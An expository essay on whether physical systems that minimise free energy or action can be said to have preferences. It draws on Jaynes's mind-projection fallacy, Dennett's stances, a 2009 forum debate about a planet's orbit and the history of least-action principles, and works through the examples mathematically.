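# Whether physical systems that minimise a free-energy-like quantity have preferences, and the mind-projection fallacy

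## What a physical potential, a preference and the mind-projection fallacy are

Physicists describe much of nature by naming a quantity and showing that it ends up as small as circumstances allow. When a river runs downhill, for instance, its gravitational energy falls. Economists describe choice in nearly the same way. They can describe a hungry person's search for food as maximising a number called utility, or equivalently as minimising its negative. Because the same mathematics describes both, the river may seem to have a rudimentary wish to reach the sea. If only the person has a wish, then anyone who sees one in the river has projected it there, which is an error of the general kind that the physicist E. T. Jaynes called the mind-projection fallacy.

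The likeness between the two cases goes beyond notation. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Samuelson (1970) considered a firm that buys ninety-nine inputs. If the firm maximises profit, its ninety-nine demand curves must be consistent with one another. For example, if a higher price for fertiliser makes it buy more caviar, a higher price for caviar must make it buy more fertiliser. Samuelson could predict this without an experiment. Thermodynamics contains relations of the same form between pressure, volume, temperature and entropy. Samuelson had learned from his teacher Edwin Wilson that such results are fundamentally theorems about curved surfaces, which is why they hold for both gases and firms. He also thought that no one would be tempted to credit a falling apple or a planet with deliberate minimising, but a 2009 exchange over whether a planet wants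 to follow its orbit showed otherwise.

### Free energy, action and variational free energy

A potential, in a broad sense, is any quantity defined on a system's states or paths whose minimum or stationary point gives the system's behaviour. Three such quantities appear in arguments about preference, and they are easy to confuse, partly because two share a name.

Thermodynamic free energy is a function of a physical system's state. At fixed temperature and volume, the relevant quantity is the Helmholtz free energy, F = U − TS, where U is the internal energy, T the absolute temperature and S the entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements match what we can observe of the system from outside. At fixed temperature and pressure, it is the Gibbs free energy, G = U + PV − TS, where P is the pressure and V the volume. Gottwald and Braun explain in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the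 Bayesian Revolution* (2020) that the concept began as a measure of how much work one can extract from a system. If all the molecules in a box moved to the left, they could drive a turbine, but if they moved randomly with the same total energy, not all of that energy could be used to drive it.

A system under these conditions changes in whatever direction lowers its free energy, and settles when no available change lowers it further. Its energy can rise in the process, as it does when ice melts. Melting 18 grams of ice raises its U + PV by about 6.0 kilojoules and its entropy by about 22 joules per kelvin. At −10 °C the entropy term is only 5.8 kilojoules, so melting would raise G, and the ice stays frozen. At +10 °C the term is 6.2 kilojoules, so melting lowers G, and the ice melts, taking up the 6.0 kilojoules from its surroundings.

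Action is calculated for a whole path. Richard Feynman explains it in *A special lecture*, a chapter of his *Lectures on Physics*. Suppose someone throws a ball up and catches it. The action of the ball's flight is its kinetic energy K minus its potential energy V at each moment, added up over time: action = ∫ (K − V) dt. An imaginary flight between the same two points in the same time, such as one that goes too high or rises too slowly, has a larger action than the real one.

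Feynman then showed why. He wrote the rival path as the true path x(t) plus a small deviation η(t) that vanishes at both ends. To first order, the action changes by ∫ (−m x″ − V′(x)) η dt. On the true path this change must be zero for every η, so the bracket must be zero at every moment. That gives m x″ = −V′(x), or mass times acceleration equals force. For a ball in flight, then, the principle of least action and Newton's law have the same content. Feynman also pointed out that the action need only be stationary, not least, which means that a small change of path makes no first-order difference to it. The principle works only for forces that derive from a potential. This excludes friction, so the principle doesn't cover the river, which loses energy to its bed all the way down. Physicists find the right action for a new kind of system by trial and error, just as they find the laws of motion.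 They choose the quantity so that it gives the observed motion, which is a reason for caution when someone calls it the system's goal.

Variational free energy ranges over probability models, and it is not an energy. Suppose that someone has an observation o, wants to know about a hidden state s, and has a model p(o, s) that assigns a probability to every combination of the two. Let q(s) be a provisional guess, a probability for each possible hidden state. The variational free energy of the guess is

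F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)],

where E_q means the average with the weights that q supplies. A small case makes it less forbidding. A model gives rain last night a probability of one half, and gives a wet pavement this morning a probability of 0.8 after rain and 0.2 after a dry night. The pavement is wet. A guess that still rates rain at one half has F = 0.92. A guess of 0.8 for rain, which is the answer from Bayes' rule, has F = 0.69, and no guess does better. That minimum equals −ln 0.5, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a wet pavement in the first place. So F measures how badly the guess fits, and it can never fall below the improbability of the data. Nothing in the calculation has units of joules.

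Variational free energy gets its name from its formula, which can be split into an average of −ln p(o, s) minus the entropy of q, the same form as U − TS. The mathematical match can be exact: with a suitable model, minimising variational free energy gives the distribution that statistical mechanics assigns to a gas. Gottwald and Braun regard it as one error measure among many that would share the same minimum, comparable to the squared error in fitting a number. Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who proposed the free energy principle, ties the two quantities more closely in *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019). On his account, thermodynamic free energy is an attribute of an ensemble of particles and variational free energy an attribute of a single particle, and once the ensemble has reached a steady state, a particle's variational free energy bounds its thermodynamic potential.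 They are still different quantities, and in living things they may even move in opposite directions. *It is useful to analyze correlation graphs* (2022), a contribution to a debate on how organisms adapt to stress, endorses a commentator's point that an organism which lowers its variational free energy builds up physical structure, and so stores more thermodynamic free energy.

### Preference and as-if preference

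A preference is a ranking of outcomes that belongs to a system and helps explain what the system does. An as-if preference is a ranking that an observer can assign to a system to describe its behaviour as pursuit of the higher-ranked outcomes. A utility function represents either kind of ranking with numbers, giving higher numbers to preferred outcomes, and an ideally rational chooser picks the option with the highest number.

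An observer can attribute as-if preferences to anything by giving the value 1 to whatever it does and 0 to everything else, so that it counts as maximising utility. Samuelson complained that the theory of consumer demand was becoming empty in this way before the mid-1930s. Economists said that people maximise their satisfaction, but when they had to define satisfaction, they ended up saying that "people do what they do". His remedy, revealed preference, was to work out which observations would refute the claim that a shopper has one fixed ranking and spends a limited income in accordance with it. For example, if a shopper buys apples when pears are just as affordable, then buys pears the next week at the same prices and with the same money, those choices are hard to reconcile with a single strict ranking.

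That remedy gives the theory testable content, but it does not distinguish shoppers from apples. The claim that a thrown ball makes its action stationary can also be refuted, and it has passed every test that the mechanics of thrown balls has passed. If a stable and testable ranking were enough for a preference, the ball would have a preference.

People who say that a system has a preference may mean any of three things: only that its behaviour fits some ranking, that a ranking inside the system guides its behaviour, or that something matters to the system, so that things can go well or badly for it.

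A system's behaviour can fit a minimisation principle without the system using that principle to guide what it does. A ray of light passing from air into water bends, and the bent path takes less time than a straight line would because light is slower in water. A route planner in a car also finds the quickest way, but it does so by comparing stored estimates of the time each road takes. Changing one of those estimates can make it choose another route even if the roads stay the same. Light has no stored list of alternative paths that could be changed in this way. Gottwald and Braun draw the same distinction between "as if" interpretations of decision-making models, in which the calculation is the modeller's tool for describing behaviour, and mechanistic ones, in which it represents what the agent actually does while reasoning.

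An argument that establishes fit does not establish guidance, and evidence of guidance does not settle whether anything matters to the system. Few people suppose that a route planner minds arriving late, for example. Conversely, a completely paralysed patient may be in severe pain yet show no behaviour to which an observer could fit a ranking. A preference in the sense defined above requires guidance. Philosophers disagree about whether it also requires mattering, and the answer bears mainly on ethics.

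### Jaynes's fallacy

Jaynes spent much of his career arguing that a probability describes what somebody knows. In *Clearing Up Mysteries*, Jaynes (1989) compared the belief that it describes something in the world to watching a film, where marks on a tiny strip of celluloid look like real objects moving across a large screen. Jaynes (1990), in *Probability Theory as Logic*, separated two forms of the error. In form (A), which later writers call positive, a person takes a product of his own imagination for a real property of nature. In form (B), the negative form, he takes his own ignorance for a fact about nature, concluding that nothing determines an event because he cannot find what does.

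Throughout, Jaynes was objecting to the treatment of probability as a physical property, like mass or length. The mathematician Mark Kac once asked him why nature should begin with the peculiar distribution that the standard equation for gases requires, in which knowing where one particle is gives no information about the others. Jaynes answered that nature prepares only states, not distributions, and Kac thought he was joking. In the same paper Jaynes observed that one could write a hundred deterministic computer programs whose output would pass for random, so no statistical test can establish an absence of causes. He held a similar view of entropy. He also applied form (B) to quantum mechanics, where most physicists disagreed with him, and experiments on entangled particles have since made local hidden causes very hard to defend. But even if nature is indeterminate in places, our failure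 to find a cause is not what makes it so, and the inference Jaynes objected to is still invalid.

One of Jaynes's examples shows how a probability can be mistaken for a physical tendency. If sugar in still water is more concentrated on one side of the glass, it spreads towards the other side, even though the laws of motion give no molecule a tendency to drift that way. In a dilute solution, each sugar molecule meets almost nothing but water, which knocks it left as often as right. Jaynes inferred where a molecule now at position x is likely to have been a moment earlier. There were more molecules on the concentrated side, so it more probably came from there. Bayes' rule turns this into an estimated drift velocity of −((δx)²/2τ) grad(ln n), where n is the concentration and (δx)² is the expected square of the distance that a molecule wanders in time τ. Einstein's formula for the rate of diffusion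 follows directly. An observer could attribute the spreading to a preference for less concentrated water, but the calculation doesn't require one.

Jaynes also applied the fallacy to wishes. His account of form (A) begins with people who knew no physics, saw a storm, asked who was causing it rather than what, and filled the sky and sea with gods that had wills like their own. Saying that a river wants to reach the sea is a milder version of the same mistake. Jaynes did not develop a theory of value, and others extended the idea from "probable" to "should". Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Mind Projection Fallacy* (Read the Sequences) took a step in that direction, using old magazine covers on which a monster from space carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had treated attractiveness as a property of the woman, when it depends on who is looking, and a creature with a different evolutionary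 history would probably not see it. Yudkowsky noted that Jaynes was mostly concerned with probability.

The extended argument is that "probable" is relative to a body of information and "should" is relative to a standard or an aim, so anyone who says what a thing should do must also say whose aim it is. This is easy to overlook in English because "should" can state an expectation, as in "The water should reach the sea by Friday", or recommend something, as in "You should see a doctor". If a dam holds the water back, the expectation was wrong, but the water hasn't failed at anything.

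Preferences differ from probabilities, though, in a way that I think limits how far the charge of projection applies. On Jaynes's view, every probability belongs to some reasoner, so it is always a mistake to treat one as a feature of the world. But hungry people really do have preferences, and an observer who attributes one to a hungry person projects nothing. Showing that someone has projected a preference onto a system therefore requires facts about that system. Form (B) of the fallacy can occur with preferences too. Someone who concludes that a bacterium wants nothing, because he cannot see how it could want anything, has mistaken his own ignorance for a fact about the bacterium.

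### Dennett's three stances

*Intentional Systems* (1971), by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, distinguishes three strategies that observers can use to predict a thing's behaviour. An observer who takes the physical stance works from the thing's composition and the laws of nature, as astronomers do with an orbit. An observer who takes the design stance assumes that the thing will work as its maker, or evolution, built it to work, for example that an alarm clock will ring at seven, whatever is inside it. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent and expects it to do what would be sensible given its beliefs and desires. In a memoir for Philosophy Now, Dennett listed people, animals, thermostats and chess-playing computers as things that can be treated this way. The requirement is easy to meet, because any object counts as an intentional system if we can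 usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will behave rationally, as the critic Stephen Stich explains in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011).

The key word is "usefully". In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett asks why we should not always prefer a chemical explanation, which is deeper and in principle more precise. One answer he considers is that we often do not know the chemistry. If that were the only reason, we would talk of preferences only because of our ignorance, and Jaynes's suspicion would apply to people as much as to rivers. Dennett thought there was another reason. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he holds that human affairs contain real patterns which persist through all sorts of physical disturbance, and which we describe in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. What kind of fact such a pattern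 is remains in dispute. In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts two views of belief. On one, having a belief is like having a virus, an objective internal matter about which an observer can guess well or badly. On the other, it is more like having style.

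## Whether a planet wants to follow its orbit

In 2009 Anna Salamon posted an outline for a series on decision theory to LessWrong, a forum about reasoning. She wanted to understand what people mean when they say that somebody "could" do one thing and "should" do another. She also asked why a designer would build a machine that uses those two ideas. A look-up table with a response for every situation might do as well, or a tangle of wires that happened to have good effects.

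A commenter called SilasBarta could not see the contrast. He thought one could describe any object as having a "could" and a "should" without making the description much more complicated. In his example, a planet "should" change its velocity and position according to the laws of motion and gravitation, and it "could" go elsewhere if other bodies had different positions and masses. He asked what it would mean for an agent not to work this way if even a planet does.

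One reply defined an agent as an algorithm that takes an input, evaluates several possible outputs and picks the one that best satisfies its preferences. "Could" refers to the options it considers, and "should" to the preferences it uses to choose among them. By this definition a planet is not an agent, because it evaluates no options, and one has to look at what goes on inside it to know that. SilasBarta was not satisfied, because Yudkowsky had claimed that one can find the laws of physics inside a single pebble. Those laws cover what would happen under all sorts of conditions, so it seemed to SilasBarta that a planet already contains its alternatives.

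Another respondent objected that where a planet goes has nothing to do with where it should go. If a planet were on a collision course with Earth, the respondent would say that it should turn away. SilasBarta replied that this "should" was relative to the respondent, not the planet, and accused the respondent of the mind-projection fallacy. Yudkowsky had used "should" for an algorithm's internal recognition of a state that it ranks higher. SilasBarta thought this sense fitted a planet, which in his view acts on a preference for moving according to gravity.

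The respondent agreed that the "should" expressed their own preference but denied committing the fallacy. Anyone who uses the word must refer to some particular preference, and the respondent had been open about whose it was. "The planet shouldn't hit Earth" meant "I should stop it, if I can". A gardener who says the rain should hold off until evening is likewise stating a preference of their own, not projecting one onto the rain.

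The charge fits SilasBarta's own position better. He took a regularity in how planets move, redescribed it as a ranking, and placed the ranking in the planet, which is Jaynes's form (A) of the error. But he may have credited the planet with a preference only to show that Salamon's definition included it, since he said that he could not tell agents from non-agents and wanted somebody to show him how. And anyone who denied the planet a preference merely because it looks nothing like a person would commit form (B). Another commenter in the thread pressed this worry by arguing that people are made of meat, and that a theory that finds preferences in meat ought to find them in trees and rocks as well, however ridiculous that seems. Either side could accuse the other of projection, so the accusation could not settle the question without some further fact about planets.

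### Wanting to be a whale

The respondent next argued that an agent with a preference tries to bring about what it ranks highest, and that it must be possible for the agent to fail. So a planet's hitting Earth doesn't show that it wanted to hit Earth. It could have wanted something else, such as to be a whale, and failed.

No possible event could frustrate SilasBarta's candidate preference. If a passing star pulled the planet away from its sun and it froze, the planet would still have moved exactly according to gravity, so its supposed wish would still be satisfied. A hungry person's wish for food, by contrast, can go unsatisfied.

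One could repair the proposal by saying that the planet wants a particular orbit, such as the ellipse Earth follows now. That want could go unsatisfied. If a push added one metre per second to Earth's speed along its path, then by Newton's laws Earth would move to a slightly larger ellipse, about 10,000 kilometres further from the Sun on average, with a year about 53 minutes longer. Leaving aside the pull of the other planets, every later year would be just as long, and nothing in Earth would detect the change or work to undo it.

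A spacecraft could coast along the same ellipse as Earth while carrying a stored description of that orbit, instruments for finding its position, and thrusters. Until something pushes them off course, gravity alone accounts for both paths. After a push, the spacecraft measures how far it has strayed (engineers call the difference an error signal) and fires its thrusters until it is back. If an engineer stores a different orbit, the spacecraft goes there instead, although the Sun pulls on it as before. Earth has no part that an engineer could alter to the same effect; if it had one, the word "wants" would have something to refer to.

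The whale argument does not show that planets lack preferences. If visible motion is never evidence against a hidden wish, then a planet may want to be a whale, and so may a stone. SilasBarta conceded that he had no evidence that a planet doesn't want to be a whale, in the sense in which people can want the impossible. The respondent thought that impossible wishes are still useful, because an unexpected opportunity may turn up, and because someone who knows of the wish knows in advance that help would be welcome. This is true of a prisoner, who will walk out if the door opens. But it is hard to say what would count as an opportunity for a planet to become a whale, or what in the planet would take it. Nothing known about planets distinguishes one such wish from another.

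Another example in the thread shows how little behaviour may reveal, even about something that certainly once had preferences. A person who has just died in 3000 BC, when no medicine can revive them, outwardly does no more than a tree does. One commenter thought the body and the tree still had different preferences because their internal structures differ. Another added that, in theory, one could recover the person's way of deciding from the brain until it decayed. One may doubt that a dead person prefers anything, but any difference in preference between the body and the tree would lie in their internal structure, and a planet's motion gives no information about what is inside the planet.

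### One orbit and many quantities

The respondent also argued that the same course of events can maximise or minimise many different functions, so nothing singles out one of them as what the system wants. On this view, it would be arbitrary to say that a planet wants to minimise its action.

*When action is not least* (Gray and Taylor, 2007) lists several principles that pick out the same motions. Among paths that take the same time, the true path makes the action stationary. Among paths that have the same energy, whatever time they take, the stationary quantity is ∫ mv ds, the mass times the speed added up along the path. If the action is held fixed instead, the travel time is stationary. One could therefore describe the planet as trying to save action, ∫ mv ds or time, and astronomers use whichever makes the problem easiest. Reversing the sign of the action turns every minimum into a maximum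 but does not change the orbit.

An older and purer case comes from optics. In 1662 Pierre de Fermat derived the bending of light at a water surface from the principle that light takes the path of least time, as Glick explains in *The principle of least action and teleological explanation in physics* (2023). His derivation requires light to be slower in water. Pierre Maupertuis derived the same bending in 1744 from the principle that ∫ mv ds is least. He believed, like Newton, that light is faster in water, according to Veldman's *Mathematizing Metaphysics* (2023). If the two speeds differ by a factor of 1.33, both theories predict that a beam entering the water at 45 degrees from the vertical continues at 32 degrees. One could therefore credit the beam with saving either time or ∫ mv ds. Later measurements showed that light is slower in water, as Fermat's derivation requires, but they did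 not show that light wants to save time.

This alone doesn't rule out a planet having preferences. People are in the same position up to a point, since there are theorems about how many goals fit any one course of behaviour. One comment in the thread suggested a possible difference between the two cases. Different arbitrary guesses about a rock's preferences will lead an interpreter to different answers, while a person's structure may lead different first guesses to nearly the same answer. No one in the thread proved this, but it is plausible because a guess about a person can be checked against their memories, plans and nervous system, and a planet's motion offers nothing comparable.

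### Improving over time

According to the respondent, SilasBarta had confused optimisers with variational laws because both involve a maximum or minimum. An optimiser improves something over time, while a variational law only describes the true solution, which it picks out by comparing the true path with slightly different ones.

A route planner may find a way across town that takes fifty minutes, then one that takes forty-three, and discard the first. Earth does not try out paths and reject those with too much action. The action belongs to a whole path, and the physicist, not Earth, compares one path with another. *Classical Mechanics from Energy Conservation* (2024) goes further and states that, despite many claims to the contrary, nobody has ever proved that more than one world is possible. It therefore bases mechanics on the conservation of energy, which is a property of the real world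 rather than of an optimal one. One can accept that Earth never had the rejected paths as options without going that far.

Improvement over time is not enough for a preference, however. Ice in a warm room lowers its free energy as it melts. A choice also need not involve visible improvement, since a chess player who has memorised an opening plays the best move at once. The respondent's distinction excludes the planet but leaves open whether things that do lower their free energy over time have preferences.

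SilasBarta's main reply was that people are physical systems too. If physics fully determines what both people and planets do, he wrote, then "should" must apply equally to both. He argued that a person could jump off a cliff if they wanted to, yet it may be physically impossible that they will, because the causes that make them up cannot lead to a jump. He saw no difference between that and a planet's inability to leave its path.

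But his sentence about the cliff contains the words "if you wanted to". If a person wanted something different, she would go somewhere else, even though the cliff and gravity were the same. A planet could go elsewhere if the Sun were lighter or if the planet had a different velocity. People and planets are both deterministic, so determinism can't distinguish them, but something else may. A physicist can calculate where the planet would have gone under other conditions, while a person on a cliff makes some of those calculations about herself, and they affect what she does next.

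Likewise, a pebble can obey the laws of physics without containing a description of them that it can consult. A commenter who was himself inclined to count rocks as agents noted that one can read almost any calculation into a rock's exchanges of heat with its surroundings. But the key needed to interpret the exchanges this way grows with the calculation, until all the computation is in the key and none is in the rock.

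### Why Gibbs free energy is the wrong potential

SilasBarta also wrote that the planet doesn't want to be a whale because that "wouldn't minimize its Gibbs Free Energy in its local domain of attraction". The last phrase refers to the region from which a system slides to the nearest low point. Water flows downhill, for example, but it won't flow up out of a hollow to reach lower ground beyond. He later called the remark a simple reality check on what one can say a planet wants.

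The respondent correctly suspected that Gibbs free energy has nothing to do with the motion of planets. Geologists use it to predict which minerals form in a planet's rock. But a kilogram of that rock, at a given temperature and pressure, has the same Gibbs free energy wherever the planet is around the Sun, so the quantity can't determine which path the planet takes.

A planet's orbit does not minimise its gravitational potential energy either. Between January and July, Earth moves from about 147 million to 152 million kilometres from the Sun. Each kilogram gains about 30 megajoules of potential energy and loses the same amount of kinetic energy as the planet slows down. The exchange reverses over the other half of the year. A planet that minimised its potential energy would end up in the Sun. Water comes to rest in a hollow because friction carries its energy away, but a planet in orbit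 meets almost no friction.

The check also gives the wrong answer for whales. If wanting meant moving toward a free-energy minimum, no whale would want to stay alive, because a living whale keeps its tissues far from that minimum by eating and breathing. The tissues approach it only after the whale dies.

At best, then, we can learn from free energy only what a planet will not turn into, though the idea that we can learn more has persisted. *Gwern is Wrong About Variational Principles* (2025) disputes a passage by the essayist Gwern, who argues that it is correct to say a river "tries" to find the path that minimises its gravitational or free energy, because the description is true, useful for prediction and mathematically equivalent to following the process step by step. Gwern extends the method to the orbits of planets. But the equivalence is a reason not to say "tries". If a step-by-step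 calculation gives the same orbit without assuming that the planet tries to do anything, then predicting the orbit successfully is no evidence that the planet is trying to follow it.

### Least action as nature's thrift

The action is the quantity that distinguishes an orbit from other paths, and eminent scientists once took it for evidence of purpose. *Causality in Physics* (2026) explains that this view is attractive because the action principle at first sight looks "almost teleological" (directed at an end), as if a particle knew all the paths open to it and chose among them.

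Maupertuis thought that nature did choose. He defined "action" as ∫ mv ds and called it the true expense of nature, which nature saves as far as possible. According to Veldman, this view requires that action be a sort of budget, that nature spend as little of it as possible, and that this rule hold for all physical processes. Mathematically, none of these requirements turned out to be met.

Nature can be said to economise on a quantity only if the quantity has a meaningful zero and its sign matters. Leonhard Euler, Maupertuis's ally, found that the sign made no difference to the physics, and that perhaps the absolute level made none either. A short stretch of path ds is the speed times a short time, v dt, so ∫ mv ds is the same as ∫ mv² dt. Leibniz had taught that mv² is conserved, so Patrick d'Arcy, a critic of Maupertuis, could ask whether nature was saving mv² or merely keeping it constant.

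D'Arcy and Jean d'Alembert also pointed to concave mirrors. When light reflects from a flat mirror, its path is shorter than any neighbouring path that touches the mirror. A concave mirror that curves sharply enough can reflect light at a point where the path is longer than those through neighbouring points. A defender could reply that nature prefers a minimum but doesn't always get one. This would give nature a preference that allows for error, as the 2009 respondent wanted, but the defender would then have to say what shows that nature has the preference when it fails to satisfy it.

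Requiring the rule to hold everywhere did the most damage. The original principle compares paths, and a balanced lever has no path. For levers, Maupertuis instead minimised the action of an imaginary tiny movement, and for collisions he minimised the action that the change of motion requires. These were new principles that resembled the old one. Euler tried to prove that the rule for bodies at rest and the rule for moving bodies were equivalent. One step of his proof relied on nature's intention to be sparing, but he ended up showing that a constant *minus* ∫ mv ds is least, which makes ∫ mv ds itself greatest. Euler wrote that the difference between a maximum and a minimum is "of no consequence in Nature itself", but if that is so, nature can hardly be intending to save action.

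After 1753 Euler stopped defending the purposive reading. Joseph-Louis Lagrange, who gave the principle its general form, described it in 1788 as a simple result of the laws of mechanics and not a metaphysical principle. Veldman argues that mathematics did more to discredit the metaphysical reading than philosophical argument or experiment did, and that no single counterexample would have been enough. The evidence for this is good in the case of d'Alembert, whose article for the *Encyclopédie* lists objections of all these kinds. It is more circumstantial for Euler, who never retracted his earlier view in print.

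### When the action is not least

The modern action, ∫ (K − V) dt, has the same trouble with minima, and a mass on a spring is enough to show it. Let the mass be m and let it oscillate without friction at angular frequency ω, so that one full swing there and back takes a time 2π/ω. Its potential energy is ½mω²x², and its action between time 0 and time T is

S = ∫ (½m x′² − ½mω²x²) dt.

As in Feynman's derivation, compare the true motion x(t) with a rival, here x(t) + εη(t), where ε sets the size of the detour. The first-order terms cancel as before, and for a spring there are no terms beyond ε², so the difference between the rival's action and the true action is exactly

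(ε²/2) ∫ m(η′² − ω²η²) dt.

The part with η′² comes from kinetic energy and always raises the action. The part with η² comes from potential energy and always lowers it. Now take the simplest detour, a single hump η = sin(πt/T). Its rate of change is (π/T) cos(πt/T), and the squares of the sine and the cosine each average one half over the interval. The difference becomes

(mε²T/4)(π²/T² − ω²).

For short intervals, the bracket is positive, so the rival path has more action than the path the mass takes. The bracket reaches zero at T = π/ω, which is half a period, and is negative for longer intervals, so the rival path then has less action.

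Suppose the mass is one kilogram, a full swing takes two seconds and the detour is ten centimetres high. Over half a second, the detour's action exceeds the true path's by 0.037 joule-seconds. Over one second, the two actions are equal. Over a second and a half, the detour's action is lower by 0.021. The true path is still not a maximum, because a detour with two humps in that second and a half has an action 0.029 higher than the true path's. Physicists call such a point a saddle, meaning that the action rises in some directions and falls in others. Gray and Taylor prove the result for every possible detour by building detours out of sine waves. They also show that the action of a true path is never a maximum in systems of this kind, because one can always add a tiny, rapid wiggle that raises the kinetic energy and hardly changes the potential energy.

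That corrects a remark in the 2009 thread, where a commenter recalled that the same system may minimise its action from some starting conditions and maximise it from others. The same point applies to the concave mirror. The reflected path is longer than other paths made of two straight segments that meet at a nearby point on the mirror, but a path with wiggles is longer still, so the reflected path is not a true maximum.

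A flight over a globe shows why the change happens. Flying due south from the North Pole is the shortest route to any point reached before the South Pole. Past the South Pole, the path is still the straightest available, but flying down the other side would have been shorter. Gray and Taylor put the corresponding limit for an orbit round the Sun at one full period. Earth's path from January to June has less action than any nearby path, but its path over eighteen months does not.

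The same forces act on Earth after the year is up as before, and the same is true of the mass on the spring after half a swing. The physicist chooses when the interval starts, so whether the path counts as a minimum depends partly on her choice. It would be strange for a planet to have a preference for least action that lapsed whenever somebody asked about a longer interval.

Gray and Taylor confirm that a path is a true one exactly when every sufficiently short piece of it has the least action. On such short pieces, the principle amounts to Newton's law of force, by which the planet accelerates according to the pull at its present position. That description contains no goal, so it doesn't support a defender's suggestion that the planet tries to minimise action from moment to moment.

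### Whether the principle is teleological

Some philosophers think this equivalence settles the question. Wolfgang Yourgrau and Stanley Mandelstam, in a standard book on variational principles, held that physicists choose between the force law and the action principle only for convenience. Others find it odd that a law refers to a whole path. Feynman asked how light could find the quickest way: "Does it smell the nearby paths, and check them against each other?"

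His own quantum theory suggests an answer. To calculate the chance that a particle arrives at some place, one adds up a contribution from every path that leads there. Each contribution is proportional to e^(iS/ħ), where S is the path's action and ħ is a very small constant. It can be pictured as an arrow whose direction depends on S/ħ. For a large object, S is enormous compared with ħ, so the arrows of neighbouring paths point in all directions and cancel out, except around the path that makes S stationary, where they line up. In 2018 the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem argued that this completely defeats the teleological reading.

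Glick doubts that physics has found a mechanism behind least action. Any quantum theory that fits the facts has to agree with the action principle where that principle works, so the agreement does not establish which explains the other. The paths also run through an abstract space of configurations, so they do not interfere as ripples on a pond do, and Feynman seems to have treated them as a device for calculating. These objections are fair, but they give little support to teleology, because the arrows all have the same length and so the sum does not rank one path above another.

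Glick nevertheless doubts that the principle is teleological in any familiar sense. He classes it with the conservation of energy, as a constraint on a system's whole history. Energy conservation rules out many motions, but few people think it gives a pendulum a goal. One mark of a constraint is that it would hold even if the detailed laws were different, and Max Planck was impressed that the action principle survived relativity when many other theorems did not. Brock and Kampourakis (2022), in *A Justification of Legitimate Teleological Explanations in Physics Education*, also appeal to necessary constraints. They defend some explanations in physics that cite an end state, but warn that students go wrong when they imply that inanimate objects act intentionally. The action principle compares actual paths with merely possible ones, and Terekhovich (2015), in *Metaphysics of the Principle of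 Least Action*, considers what those possible paths are, along with the old question about purpose.

Glick gives two reasons against reading the constraint as a goal. First, the action only has to be stationary on the true path, so that path need not be the best in any obvious sense. Glick says a maximum would do as well as a minimum. By Gray and Taylor's result, he should have said a saddle point instead of a maximum, but his argument still holds. Second, the physicist supplies the end of the path. We put in Earth's positions in January and April and use the principle to work out what happened in between, not to discover that Earth is heading for its April position.

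This matters more for a planet than Glick's own example, a beam of light, suggests. Given two positions and a travel time, two different orbits typically connect them, one for each way round the Sun. Gray and Taylor show that if the journey takes less than a full period, each orbit has less action than any path close to it. A planet that cared only about making its action stationary could therefore take either, but the one it follows depends on its velocity in January.

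## Whether a molecule prefers low energy

A planet follows a single path, but a molecule in a warm liquid visits many states, gaining and losing energy as its neighbours knock into it. It spends more time in any given low-energy state than in any given high-energy one, and a simple formula gives the proportions. Economists and psychologists use the same formula to model people who usually, but not always, pick the option they like best. If a shared formula could ever show that a physical system has a preference, it should do so here.

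Suppose a molecule has two shapes, one relaxed and one strained, and the strained shape has more energy. In surroundings at absolute temperature T, the probability of a state with energy E is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. If the energy gap between the two shapes is 2kT, the strained shape is exp(−2), or 0.135, times as probable as the relaxed one, so the molecule is relaxed 88% of the time. At half the temperature, the same gap is four times the new kT, and the molecule is relaxed 98% of the time.

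In the standard model of a noisy chooser, a person picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's utility and β measures how reliably she picks the option with higher utility. If tea is worth two units more to her than coffee and β is 1, she drinks tea on 88% of mornings. If β is 2, she drinks it on 98%, and if β is zero, on half. Replacing U with −E and β with 1/kT turns this formula into the molecule's. One can therefore call low energy the molecule's preference and temperature a measure of how unreliably it follows that preference, and every prediction will still be correct.

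### The cost of making a decision

The match has a deeper basis than a shared exponential. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derived the chooser's formula from the idea that deciding takes effort. They began with a single gas molecule moving around a box at a fixed temperature. Pushing it with a piston into a fraction p of the volume takes work equal to −kT ln p, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for half the box at room temperature. Nobody knows which half the molecule is in before the push, but they do afterwards, so settling the question takes energy. The same holds for a coin, a door, or a train that may face north or south, though turning a train takes far more energy per bit of information.

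They then set the gas aside and kept three assumptions. The cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on how probable the narrower set was, it is higher when that set was less probable, and the costs of successive steps add up. Because the probabilities of successive steps multiply while their costs add, the cost has to be a logarithm, −(1/β) ln p, where p is the probability of the narrower set. Here β is the amount of information the decision-maker gains per unit of whatever it spends, such as time, money or effort.

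A decision-maker starts with habits, which give each option x a probability p₀(x), and by thinking moves to new probabilities p(x). What she gains, after paying for the thought, is

Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/p₀(x)].

To find the best p, define q(x) = p₀(x) exp(βU(x))/Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for U and substituting it above turns the whole expression into

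(1/β) ln Z − (1/β) Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)].

The remaining sum is never negative and is zero only when p equals q. So she does best by choosing with probabilities q, which are the noisy chooser's probabilities weighted by habit.

Suppose the tea drinker values coffee at 0 and tea at 2, β is 1, and she has no initial leaning. If she doesn't think at all, she gets 1.00 on average. If she makes sure to choose tea every morning, she gets 2, minus 0.69 for the thinking this takes, which leaves 1.31. Choosing tea 88% of the time leaves 1.43, the highest value any proportion gives. On this account, her occasional coffee is not a mistake, because the extra thinking needed to avoid it would subtract more than the extra tea would add.

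If every option starts out equally probable, and we again substitute −E for U and kT for 1/β, her net gain is TS minus the average energy, plus a constant. Apart from the constant, this is the negative of the Helmholtz free energy. The molecule's probabilities minimise free energy for the same mathematical reason that hers maximise utility minus a penalty for thinking.

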